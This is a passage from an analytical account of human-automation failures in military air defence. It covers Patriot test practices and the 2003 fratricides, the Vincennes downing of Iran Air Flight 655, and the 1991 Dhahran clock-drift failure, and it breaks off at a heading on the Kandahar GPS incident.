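Most early assessments examined how well the console suited the soldier. Reviewers checked controls, displays and symbols against a military standard for human engineering, and collected experienced users' opinions through questionnaires and interviews. Hawley sees nothing wrong with these methods in themselves. They suited the first Patriot, which was only a step beyond the older Hawk missile system. As upgrades added automation, the crew's job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but reviewers kept assessing the same things.

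Neither method was likely to reveal the danger. A reviewer can confirm that a missile symbol is legible, red and in the right place on the map without learning whether the object is a missile. An operator can answer a questionnaire only from experience. Soldiers who have never seen the computer mislabel an aircraft "don't know what they don't know", in Hawley's words, so they cannot report that the mistake is hard to catch.

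The Army had also divided MANPRINT into separate fields, including human factors engineering, personnel, training and safety, each with its own interests to protect. The regulation called for integrating the fields but created no mechanism to do it. On the Patriot, more automation changed the crew's job, which then required more skill and therefore longer and different training. A specialist who reviewed only one of these fields could find nothing alarming.

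Hawley's team found that many of the human performance failures of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier test results. They were usually called isolated training issues that the Army school or the units could fix later, and most were never fixed.

The label mattered because it determined how the Army followed up on test findings. If testers found a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan before release, and an independent evaluator monitored its progress. A training fault went instead to the Training and Doctrine Command and the major commands that ran the units. The evaluator judged that he had no authority to demand a plan from any of them, and they did not have to acknowledge the problem. So once reviewers relabelled a problem as a training issue, nobody had a duty to solve it. This is firmer evidence than Hawley's remarks about culture, because it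 concerns who had authority over whom. The label was often accurate, and Hawley himself wanted far better training, but the Army was wrong to treat it as a reason to proceed.

### The assumption nobody tested

Developers and testers knew that track classification was unreliable, but they assumed that operators would compensate. According to Hawley, nobody tested this assumption. The Army's test rules classed soldier performance under supportability rather than system performance, which encouraged testers to evaluate the hardware and software first and rely on a questionnaire to assess the soldiers.

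Testing whether crews caught wrong labels would have taken some effort. If a crew catches each wrong label with probability *c*, the chance of catching *n* in a row is *cⁿ*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews catch at least 90 per cent of wrong labels, testers would need to see 29 caught in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. To show with the same confidence that crews catch at least 99 per cent, they would need 299. An ordinary exercise produces few wrong labels or none, so testers would have to plant them without warning the crews.

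The assumption that crews would compensate for the Patriot's errors may have been mostly true and still unsafe. If Patriot screens showed 200 false missile tracks in 2003 and crews fired at two, they caught 99 per cent of them, and three airmen still died. Reviewers therefore needed to specify how often crews had to catch errors, as well as test whether they did.

"Missed" is also not quite the right word, because in 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the human side of automation in air defence and warned system and training developers against relying on automatic mode. He "got nowhere", but after the war a senior warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The Army Research Laboratory issued the paper only in 2005 and the 1992 version was never public, so outsiders cannot judge how specific the original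 warning was. Hawley concedes that specialists like him are much better at predicting what kinds of error a design will produce than when or how often those errors will occur.

The general danger was already known. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the US cruiser Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988 had both led to wide discussion of how people supervise complex systems. Hawley's team found no mention of either event in the Patriot's MANPRINT documents. In 2007, Hawley concluded that the problem never got into the assessments, but he could not say for certain that everyone had overlooked it.

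### The remedies, and the Build 6 test

Hawley's team gave Vane two main recommendations. The first was to re-examine the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire. The second was to develop crews with much more expertise. Hawley notes that the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions a month later and wanted training to include "unbriefed surprises", events the crew hasn't been warned about.

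The main element of the new command arrangements was a fire coordination centre inside the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, the decision to fire would move there from the two soldiers in the control station and their battalion director. The branch was accepting that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an air battle. The new centre had to give its crew a more accurate picture of the sky in time to act on it. Hawley put the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry put it at about a minute. A larger team could consult an aircraft controller in a minute, but in ten seconds it could do little more than the two soldiers in the van. Even with enough time, a larger team could still make mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser with such a centre, had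 done.

The Army tried the idea during an operational test of Post-Deployment Build 6, the software meant to correct many of the faults exposed in 2003. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006. Instructors completed the scheduled training events, but the soldiers did not reach the performance objectives. Standards were too low, feedback was poor, and the unit spent too little time on air battles, its main task in the test. Once the test began, fratricides recurred "all-too-frequent[ly]". So did the conditions that lead to them, which were dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Test planners rewrote some events to match what the crews could handle.

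The crews were poorly prepared, and Hawley warned that a test with unready crews cannot separate the software's effects from the soldiers'. By that reasoning, the recurring fratricides do not prove that the Build 6 corrections had failed, and the tests did not fairly evaluate the fire coordination centre. But soldiers with the same inadequate training would have operated the system in war. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that Build 6 demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided.

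Outdated methods do not seem to explain the whole failure. Using better methods, the human factors team next looked for the right problem, found it and made a strong case. But the team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the software, on the promise of later fixes. The request for release mostly ignored the human performance and training problems, and the decision-makers could still proceed without addressing the evidence they had been given.

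The air defence school did begin work on a new approach to training, with more deliberate practice and fewer drills, and it tried this out in one air defence unit. Hawley called this a tentative first step.

### Hawley's judgement in 2017

Ten years later, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that the Patriot could be wrong. The Army had added oversight of engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. The Air Force still had authority over any Patriot shot. But training was not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In operational tests of newer software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for.

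By then he was less hopeful about automated weapons in general and no longer sure what "adequately trained" could mean for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system. He placed the Patriot in what the design researcher Donald Norman called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. The computer was not reliable enough for crews to leave it alone, and people were not good at stepping in when it failed. A legal requirement for "positive human control" had done little to help because, in his experience, officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet it.

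He also blamed the order in which the Pentagon develops weapons. Officials set detailed requirements at the start and leave most serious evaluation until just before a formal decision. A review at that stage can find a flawed operating concept, but officials have little time or money left to change the design.

Hawley is pessimistic, but he names nuclear submarines, air traffic control and aircraft carrier decks as places where people do perform reliably in complex and unpredictable conditions. He thought that Patriot units fell short of that standard and that reaching it would be hard, partly because such organisations often end up at odds with the larger bodies they belong to. If they can reach it, part of the Patriot's trouble comes from personnel policy, such as how long soldiers stay in the job.

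### Later Patriot software

Official testers and auditors, who had no stake in Hawley's argument, reported some of the same weaknesses. *Patriot Modernization* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, drew on a 2012 test of Build 7. The auditors found that the Patriot classified and identified objects significantly better than in 2003 but still did not meet its requirements. They warned that the remaining shortfalls could lead to erroneous engagements or fratricide. Individual batteries also still lacked the direct link to the other services' systems that they had needed in 2003.

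The Army next tested Build 8, finishing in November 2017. It added a newer form of IFF, better identification and measures against false tracks. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office is independent of the programmes it assesses, judged Build 8's effectiveness comparable to or better than Build 7's. DOT&E also reported "long-standing shortfalls" in training and new problems in human systems integration, but its only recommendation was to fix the integration problems. By then, the Army had already used the same test data to support fielding.

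As with Build 6, the software went to units despite documented human problems. This time, however, an independent office publicly made those problems the subject of its main recommendation. The details are classified, so the public record does not show whether the new problems affected a crew's ability to catch a wrong label or something less serious.

### The integrated battle command system

The Army's larger response is to replace the Patriot's own control stations with the Integrated Battle Command System, in which soldiers work in engagement operations centres that can draw on several kinds of radar and direct launchers across a network. According to GAO, the system is intended to improve identification because it could compare the radars' differing classifications of the same object and resolve the conflicts, and longer-range data could give commanders more time to decide. That could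 supply the independent evidence that the batteries tracking Lieutenant White's aircraft lacked. But if the network mislabels an object, the wrong label appears in every centre at once.

An initial operational test ran from August 2021 to October 2022. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the evaluation covered whether the system's design and training enabled soldiers to operate it. This was an advance on the old questionnaires about controls and symbols. But DOT&E still placed this question under "suitability", along with failure rates and repair times, while "effectiveness" covered whether the system gave soldiers the capabilities and information they needed. Hawley had objected to a similar division in 2007. The test results are classified. The Army won approval for full-rate production in April 2023, before it had finished correcting known deficiencies.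 A year later, DOT&E was still recommending that it complete and demonstrate the corrections.

Accounts of the next test, which began in June 2025, differ. Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, an article on the Army's website, called a successful flight test on 2 October the "culmination" of the whole test. Soldiers engaged two manoeuvring cruise missiles in that flight test. But DOT&E, in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, expected testing to last into early 2026 because the Army had to repeat simulated trials after problems with its simulation tools. DOT&E's account deserves more weight, because two cruise missiles over a desert range reveal little about how crews would identify aircraft in a crowded sky, and the simulations were the part of the test meant to supply a realistic threat. The Army needs the results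 to decide on full release to its operational Patriot battalions.

Other parts of the network are less mature. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* rated the Patriot's planned new radar "not currently suitable" after trials in late 2024, mainly because it was unreliable and slow to set up and move. DOT&E also lacked enough data to judge the radar's effectiveness against ballistic missiles because simulations were invalid. The Army still planned to send two early radars to Guam. In trials of another new launcher, DOT&E recorded frequent communications faults between it and the engagement operations centre. An operating concept that relies on the network to correct a battery's mistakes works only if the battery is connected, and the battery that shot down the Tornado was barely in touch with its battalion.

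In the same annual report, the test office promised to look more closely at operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and noted that surveys are often the only way to measure them. Hawley objected to using surveys as the sole source of data. Surveys can show how hard a crew found its work, but testers would have to plant wrong labels to measure how many the crew would catch.

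## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. In the Patriot shootdowns, the crews had trusted a computer that mislabeled the target, but the Vincennes's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner's height, speed and IFF code correctly throughout.

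Most of what the public knows about those minutes comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, with comments by General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty had the Vincennes's data tapes and witnesses from several ships. From the tapes, analysts reconstructed the flight and many of the operators' button presses second by second, but they could not recover what the captain and his senior officers had on their consoles.

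### An open-ocean system in a narrow sea

Aegis links a powerful radar to the ship's tracking computers, displays and missiles. According to EBSCO, the Vincennes was designed to defend the US fleet from multiple air and surface attacks, with a crew that monitored an automatic system and could override it. This arrangement, called supervisory control, suits the open ocean, where attackers have a long way to fly and airliners are seldom climbing from a nearby airport.

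In the Persian Gulf, 18 commercial air routes covered at least half of the navigable water, and airlines made more than 1,000 flights a week. Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, was 47 nautical miles from the Vincennes that morning. At the airliner's final speed of about 380 knots, an aircraft detected by radar at 150 miles would need 22 minutes to come within 10 miles of the ship, while Flight 655 took a little over seven minutes.

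Fogarty judged that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones "were designed primarily for the open ocean environment", and that its weapons often reacted faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Crowe conceded that working close to an airfield on land could severely erode Aegis's advantages, but he called this "not the fault of the system but geography". Even if the system was not faulty, his explanation describes a mismatch between Aegis and its mission.

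The Navy had a reason to accept the mismatch. Iran had built launch sites for Silkworm anti-ship missiles near the Strait of Hormuz. The missiles would reach a ship in seconds, and Crowe considered an Aegis cruiser the best defence against them. The operating concept therefore suited one threat in the strait well but made little provision for telling airliners from fighters.

The crew's preparation had the same gap. The Vincennes left for the Gulf at short notice in April and missed two exercises that ships normally completed first. In a substitute exercise near the Philippines, the crew had to distinguish 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic, which they did mainly by using Mode IV IFF. That system identifies friendly aircraft, so it could not help a crew tell an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter.

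A standing order from the regional headquarters also required crews to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas kept this label until it was cleared. Crist undertook to correct the order after the shootdown.

### Seven minutes

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iraq had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, and revised rules of engagement had since stressed that American captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In April 1988, Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with US ships. In late June, Iran moved at least one F-14 there, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend.

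At about 06:15 GMT on 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, closed in and opened fire on the boats at 06:43. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters.

Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late, and the cruiser's radar detected it almost at once. The airport tower had given it code 6760 in Mode III, an IFF mode that both civil and military aircraft use. The tower had not told the pilot about the gunfight. He climbed steadily along an established airway 20 miles wide, staying three or four miles from its centre line.

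The Vincennes began radio warnings at 06:49. A minute later, an operator saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and reports of an F-14 spread through the combat information centre. A gun jammed in the same minute. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep its other gun on the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles.

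At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the ship's senior air defence officer told headquarters that an F-14 was approaching and that the Vincennes meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters had no usable real-time data link to check the report, but agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. Around the same time, an officer who had seen the track slowly rising said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers acknowledged him.

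Rogers held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. At about 15 miles, he began to hear reports that it was descending. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner eight miles away at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

Fogarty estimated that Rogers had known of the possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds, during which he was mostly attending to the gunboats. Rogers thought he had little room left. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and his ship's defences became less effective inside 10 miles.

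Aegis fired on the crew's command. The officer who coordinated the ship's own air defence had qualified only through on-the-job training. He repeatedly pressed buttons to assign and engage without completing the sequence, and each time the console displayed the prompt "select weapon".

### An IFF reply from the airfield

The ship's main computers interrogated aircraft automatically and attached each reply to a track. For Flight 655 they recorded only Mode III, code 6760. The identification operator also had a separate indicator that displayed replies from a distance he set, the range gate, without necessarily tying them to a track. He selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate, which an operator had to move by hand, stayed over Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals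 unusually far that day, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply.

Before that reply, the traffic at Bandar Abbas favoured an airliner. Airlines had six departures scheduled that Sunday (Fogarty counted ten because he listed each destination separately), while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from the field over the previous week. The gunfight made a fighter more likely, though nobody can say by how much. The effect of the reply on the odds is

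*odds of an F-14 after the reply = odds before × P(reply if an F-14 took off) / P(reply if an airliner took off)*.

With the gate on the aircraft, a Mode II reply would have been far more likely from a military aircraft than from an airliner, because Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II. With the gate over the airfield, a parked military aircraft could have replied regardless of which type had just taken off. The reply was then about equally likely whether the departing aircraft was military or civilian, so it was almost worthless as evidence. The operator's indicator showed the same code wherever the gate was.

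Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, challenged the track again and received only a Mode III response, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14. Mode III alone would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft used it too.

The source of the stray reply is still uncertain. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a later account, names an F-14 on the ground as the most likely source. Fogarty thought it could have been an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. He also noted that a C-130 took off using Mode I code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode II code 1100. But that C-130 left the runway as Vincennes launched its missiles, about four minutes after the first reports of an F-14.

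Flight 655's transponder replied correctly until the missiles hit, whereas a missing IFF reply contributed to the Tornado's loss in 2003.

### One aircraft with two numbers

American and allied ships shared tracks over a data link, giving each track a four-digit number so that every ship could refer to an aircraft by the same number. The Vincennes first reported Flight 655 as 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131, and the Vincennes's system adopted that number. At 06:51 the British warship HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, at least 100 miles away.

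A minute later, someone at a Vincennes console selected track 4474 for five seconds. Its range was 110 miles, its altitude 11,900 feet and its speed 448 knots.

All of this comes from Fogarty's timeline. Later analysts have suggested that someone on board asked about the approaching aircraft by its old number and received the other aircraft's figures. The speed that the Vincennes reported for its target after the shootdown, 445 knots, fits this suggestion. Flight 655's recorded speed was only about 385 knots when the missiles left the ship. But the reported height of 7,800 feet matches neither the friendly aircraft's recorded height nor the airliner's, and the tapes do not show that anyone passed on what he saw in those five seconds.

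Fogarty ruled out a track mix-up since no two aircraft had shared track number 4131. This does not rule out the later mix-up theory, because the number reassigned from one aircraft to another was 4474.

### Height without a trend

Rogers and his senior officers watched the battle on four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed a track's position, course, speed and identity, but not its current height. To find the height, an operator had to select the track and read a text panel on his own console, where height appeared as a number alongside range, speed, bearing and other data. Fogarty's list of the items on the panel does not include whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

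To detect a climb, someone therefore had to compare two readings taken at different times. The ship's recorded warnings to the aircraft contained enough information to do this. Its radio operators gave the aircraft's height as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 feet at 06:52. They read the figures accurately, but they were busy addressing the aircraft, and nobody else in the room had the job of noticing that the figures were rising.

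Crist blamed the senior air defence officer for passing on reports of a descent without looking at his own console, which Crist wrote "would have immediately shown increasing not decreasing altitude". This is slightly too strong, since a single look would have shown only the current altitude, not whether it was rising. But that altitude was above 12,000 feet, which would have given anyone who remembered the earlier reports reason to question a descent.

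The Department of Defense set the crew's recollections beside the tapes. These are some of the heights in feet:

| Distance from the ship | Recorded height | Height an operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 miles | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 miles | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 miles | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The same man remembered the aircraft as higher than it was at 25 miles and lower than it was at 10 miles, so he recalled a climb of more than 4,000 feet as a descent of about the same size.

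Fogarty suggested that one supervisor did see a reading of 7,800 feet but misremembered when, because the wrecked airliner fell through that altitude about half a minute after the missiles struck. He also thought the tactical information coordinator, the main source of the descent reports, might have called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused range with altitude on his panel.

The coordinator's testimony fits that last possibility quite well. He remembered a steady 11,000 feet until the aircraft was 11 miles away, and 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Crist described his reports as a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what he would have reported if he mistook the falling range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet. This does not explain why colleagues remembered a descent starting at 20 miles or more. Crowe noted that three other people had supported the coordinator,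 but that it was unclear whether they had reached their conclusions independently. Many of the crew were listening to the same crowded voice circuit and may have reinforced one another's mistake, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

### The dispute over the design

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's information alone. To explain why the crew's testimony differed from the ship's data tapes, he brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They pointed to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they are already convinced is happening. Psychologists who testified to Congress said that the design of the displays had contributed.

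These positions are compatible, because a warship's displays have to work for people under stress. When an operator confuses range with altitude, both stress and the display contribute to the error.

The inquiry's recommendations support the psychologists more than its verdict on Aegis does. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a range gate that followed the selected track. Crowe suggested displaying "ascending" or "descending" and asked for more human engineering. After visiting a mock-up of Aegis, he thought a captain should not have to shift his attention between displays to find vital data. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays and test operators psychologically. The Navy later sponsored research on displays to support decisions under stress.

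It is unclear whether better displays would have saved Flight 655, and the senior officers disagreed about it. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought neither the report nor the F-14 label was critical, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft closing on his ship.

If Crowe was right, the operating concept mattered more than the displays. Apart from the gunfight and the shortage of time, nearly all the problems he listed as ones Rogers could not discount would have applied to any airliner on that route. It would have taken off from a field that the military also used, flown towards the ship and given off no distinctive signals. It might well not have answered the warnings either. The ship sent five of them on a military distress frequency, although the headquarters had briefed crews that commercial aircraft would not answer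 there. The warnings on the civil distress frequency gave a course and speed but no flight number, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen. Crowe wrote that proof of the aircraft's innocence "never came", but under the protocol an airliner had few ways to supply it.

Crowe's argument may go too far, because Rogers had already let the aircraft pass his intended firing point at 20 miles. He might have waited longer if he had known that it was climbing on a civil air route. Fogarty considered height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

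President Reagan's first statement called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names Commander Lustig as the officer whom investigators faulted for not verifying what he told Rogers. According to the Department of Defense, Crist had reported an administrative censure of one officer, but Carlucci directed him to withdraw it. Fogarty and Crowe also held Iran responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

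The Vincennes crew accepted one stray reply from a secondary device but neglected the main computers, which had the right answer, so the case does not fit automation bias well. The crew needed to know which of the machine's outputs to trust. Advice to trust the machine less would have been useful to the Patriot crews of 2003 and to the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, in 2024, but it could have made matters worse on the Vincennes.

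### What the crew of the Sides saw

USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft on its own radar. Sides did not have Aegis, but its crew correctly saw that the aircraft was climbing. One sailor recalled identifying it as a "Haj" flight, the ships' nickname for the regular Iranian airliner. Another recalled that someone had reported this to the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness judged that the aircraft was no threat even if it was a fighter, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships and partly because it was emitting no radar signals.

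The comparison with the Sides suggests that expectation alone does not explain the error, since people on the Sides also heard the Vincennes announce an F-14 over the radio. The stress explanation fits better because the Sides was not fighting gunboats, although one observer remembered yelling in its control room about a commercial aircraft. The comparison is also consistent with the psychologists' view, because sailors with less advanced equipment picked up the one trend that mattered.

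But the ships' situations differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. The airliner was flying almost straight at the Vincennes but across the Sides's position, and the captain of the Sides did not have to decide whether to fire. His crew also gave their statements after learning what the aircraft was, which may have sharpened their memories.

By 06:51 the Sides was under Rogers's tactical control and sharing data with his ship. Fogarty's timeline includes no message telling Rogers that anyone aboard the Sides thought the aircraft was an airliner, but the Sides did broadcast the last warning on the civil distress frequency. A second opinion, which the Patriot batteries lacked in 2003, was therefore available to Rogers, but nobody asked for it or passed it on.

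Aboard the Vincennes, the officer who said "possible COMAIR" worked amid the same gunfire and F-14 reports as everyone else, and another officer in the same room never saw the aircraft descend. The displays and the stress therefore made the error easier to make, but not inevitable. Rogers took his air picture mainly from Lustig, who was also handling the radio link to headquarters. Fogarty found that combining these roles had weakened Lustig's ability to assess the track independently. Lustig in turn relied on the coordinator, who used every gap on a crowded circuit to say the aircraft was descending and was reportedly shouting by the end.

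## Hidden assumptions in software: the Patriot clock of 1991 and the GPS receiver of 2001

When software goes wrong because a crew is using it in a way its programmers did not expect, the crew is worse off than the officers of the Vincennes, who could have looked up the airliner's correct height and speed on the ship's computers. An unstated assumption about use contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, when a Patriot battery did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Patriot's software was accurate enough only if crews restarted it every few hours. Another such assumption probably contributed to the deaths of three Special Forces soldiers and a disputed number of their Afghan allies, who were killed by an American bomb near Kandahar on 5 December 2001. The man who called in the bomb was using a GPS receiver that showed its own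 position when it started up.

### A weapon built to keep moving

The main source for Dhahran is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, then called the General Accounting Office. GAO's auditors interviewed the Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, and read the Army's own analyses. They then checked the Army's explanation against the programs, down to individual machine instructions.

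The Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They expected each battery to operate for only a few hours and then move to avoid detection. Barbera (1994), in *The Patriot Missile System*, lists "high mobility and speedy emplacement" among the requirements that came out of air defence studies in the 1960s. The designers reduced the cabling so that crews could set up faster. But Barbera notes that the Army in Europe placed some Patriot units in rear areas to defend valuable sites, so a long stay in one place was conceivable even there.

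In the Gulf, the Army generally put its batteries in permanent positions to protect bases and cities, so the crews had little reason to move. They also had good reason to leave the system running, since a Scud took only about seven minutes from launch to impact. Scuds flew at five or six times the speed of sound. Both changes made the clock error more harmful, because its effect grew with the system's running time and the target's speed.

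### A tenth of a second in 24 bits

The Patriot's computer counted the time since it had last started as a whole number of tenths of a second. The count itself caused no trouble, but to predict where a missile would appear next, the program had to convert it to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth.

One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits, 0.000110011001100..., repeat forever, but the computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long, so the digits had to be cut off. GAO did not print the stored value, but its figures for the drift match one tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is 209,715/2,097,152, or about 0.0999999046. This is too small by one part in 1,048,576, so the computer's time in seconds was too small by the same proportion, about one part in a million.

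After a running time *t*, the clock error is therefore *t* / 1,048,576. A missile flying at speed *v* travels a distance *v* times as large during that error, so the computer's prediction is off by

*shift* = *vt* / 1,048,576.

The shift mattered because of the range gate, the area of sky where the radar looks for a target it has already detected. The radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer calculates where the object should be next, and the range gate filters out everything outside that area. If the radar then finds an object inside the area, the system confirms it as a Scud and can engage it.

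Israeli measurements showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Project officials told GAO that the Patriot would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, because a target that should be in the middle of the gate would then be at its edge. The shift grows steadily with time, so it reaches 50 per cent after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. The first three columns below are GAO's figures, and the last extends the Israeli measurement.

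| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 per cent |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 per cent |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 per cent |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 per cent |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 per cent |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 per cent |

The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second, or roughly Mach 6. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as about Mach 5. At that speed the 100-hour shift would be about 575 metres, and the radar would still have been searching far from the missile.

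The same code would have done little harm in the war its designers had planned for. After four hours of running, the shift for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour is about 9 metres. The shift at Dhahran was about 75 times as large, because the Scud flew three times as fast and the battery had been running 25 times as long.

To predict a missile's next position, a computer needs only the time since the last detection. If it takes the start and end of that interval from the same slow clock, nearly all of the error cancels when it subtracts one from the other. Over a one-second gap, the remaining error would amount to about 2 millimetres of missile flight. The full drift can matter only if the program compared two times whose errors differed, and GAO does not say where in the software that happened.

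### A warning without a number

The Army learned of the drift two weeks before the attack. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and the project office received their data on 11 February.

Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They still used the data to confirm the loss of accuracy, corrected the software, and released the new version on 16 February. But they did not use the data to calculate how long the system could run before it stopped tracking Scuds, although the calculation is simple.

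On 21 February the project office sent a message warning users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and telling them that a software change was on its way. The office did not specify how long "very long" was. Officials told GAO that they saw no need for more detailed guidance because they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets, the same assumption that had made the rounding error seem harmless.

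A crew reading the message could not tell whether it applied to them. After a month of war, soldiers in a fixed position might well have considered a day of continuous running normal and two weeks very long. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have removed the danger. Restarting reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so a battery would have been offline for about 0.3 per cent of the time. Crews would not want to restart during an attack, but the six batteries protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports could have taken turns.

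Alpha Battery, which guarded Dhahran Air Base, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived on the night of 25 February. Its last restart therefore probably came at about the time of the 21 February warning message or shortly before it. For roughly the last 80 of those 100 hours, the battery could not have tracked any Scud. Steady attacks might have exposed the fault earlier, but according to the US Army history *The Patriot Air Defense System*, Scud launches had almost ceased after the first two weeks of the war.

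The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Installing a new version also took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two, and the Army changed the software six times during the conflict. Giving a specific run time in the 21 February message would have required neither transport nor installation.

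### How far the clock explains the loss

The Scud hit a metal warehouse in Al Khobar, near Dhahran, where the Army was temporarily housing more than 100 soldiers. The strike killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97. The Army history records only that a lone Scud got past the Patriot defences, and does not mention the clock. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* relayed a newspaper report that Army investigators had found a computer failure that "paralyzed" the system. GAO, however, describes a computer that ran its program correctly and needed only a restart, whereas "paralyzed" suggests a breakdown.

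Because GAO checked the code itself, its account of why Alpha Battery did not engage is strong. It is less certain that an accurate clock would have saved the soldiers, because the Patriot's success rate against Scuds in that war is disputed and an interceptor might have missed. GAO also does not explain why the other five batteries at Dhahran did not fire. They may have been too far away, since each battery could defend an area 6 to 12 miles across, according to the Army history.

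Putting a person in charge of firing would not have helped. The Army history reports that many batteries switched to manual mode after the night of 21 January, when Scuds broke up as they fell and filled the radar screens with extra targets. A soldier then launched each interceptor, but only when the computer prompted him. Manual mode gave crews a chance to reject a false target, which is what the Patriot crews of 2003 needed, but it was no help against a real missile that the computer never presented as a target.

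GAO reasonably called the fault a software problem, since programmers could have written extra code to make up for the short registers, and in February 1991 they did so within days. But the operating concept also did not fit the mission, because an error that was negligible in the use the designers expected became disabling when the Army used the system differently. Calling the fault only a bug leaves out the officials who knew about the drift but did not ask how long the crews were running their systems.

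More testing might not have revealed it. Barbera describes a 1977 decision to deploy the Patriot two years early, which replaced a planned round of developmental and operational testing with checks on the first production equipment. In either programme, testers who shared the designers' assumption would have had little reason to leave the system on for four days. The Army ran an endurance test only after the war.

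### The receiver near Kandahar

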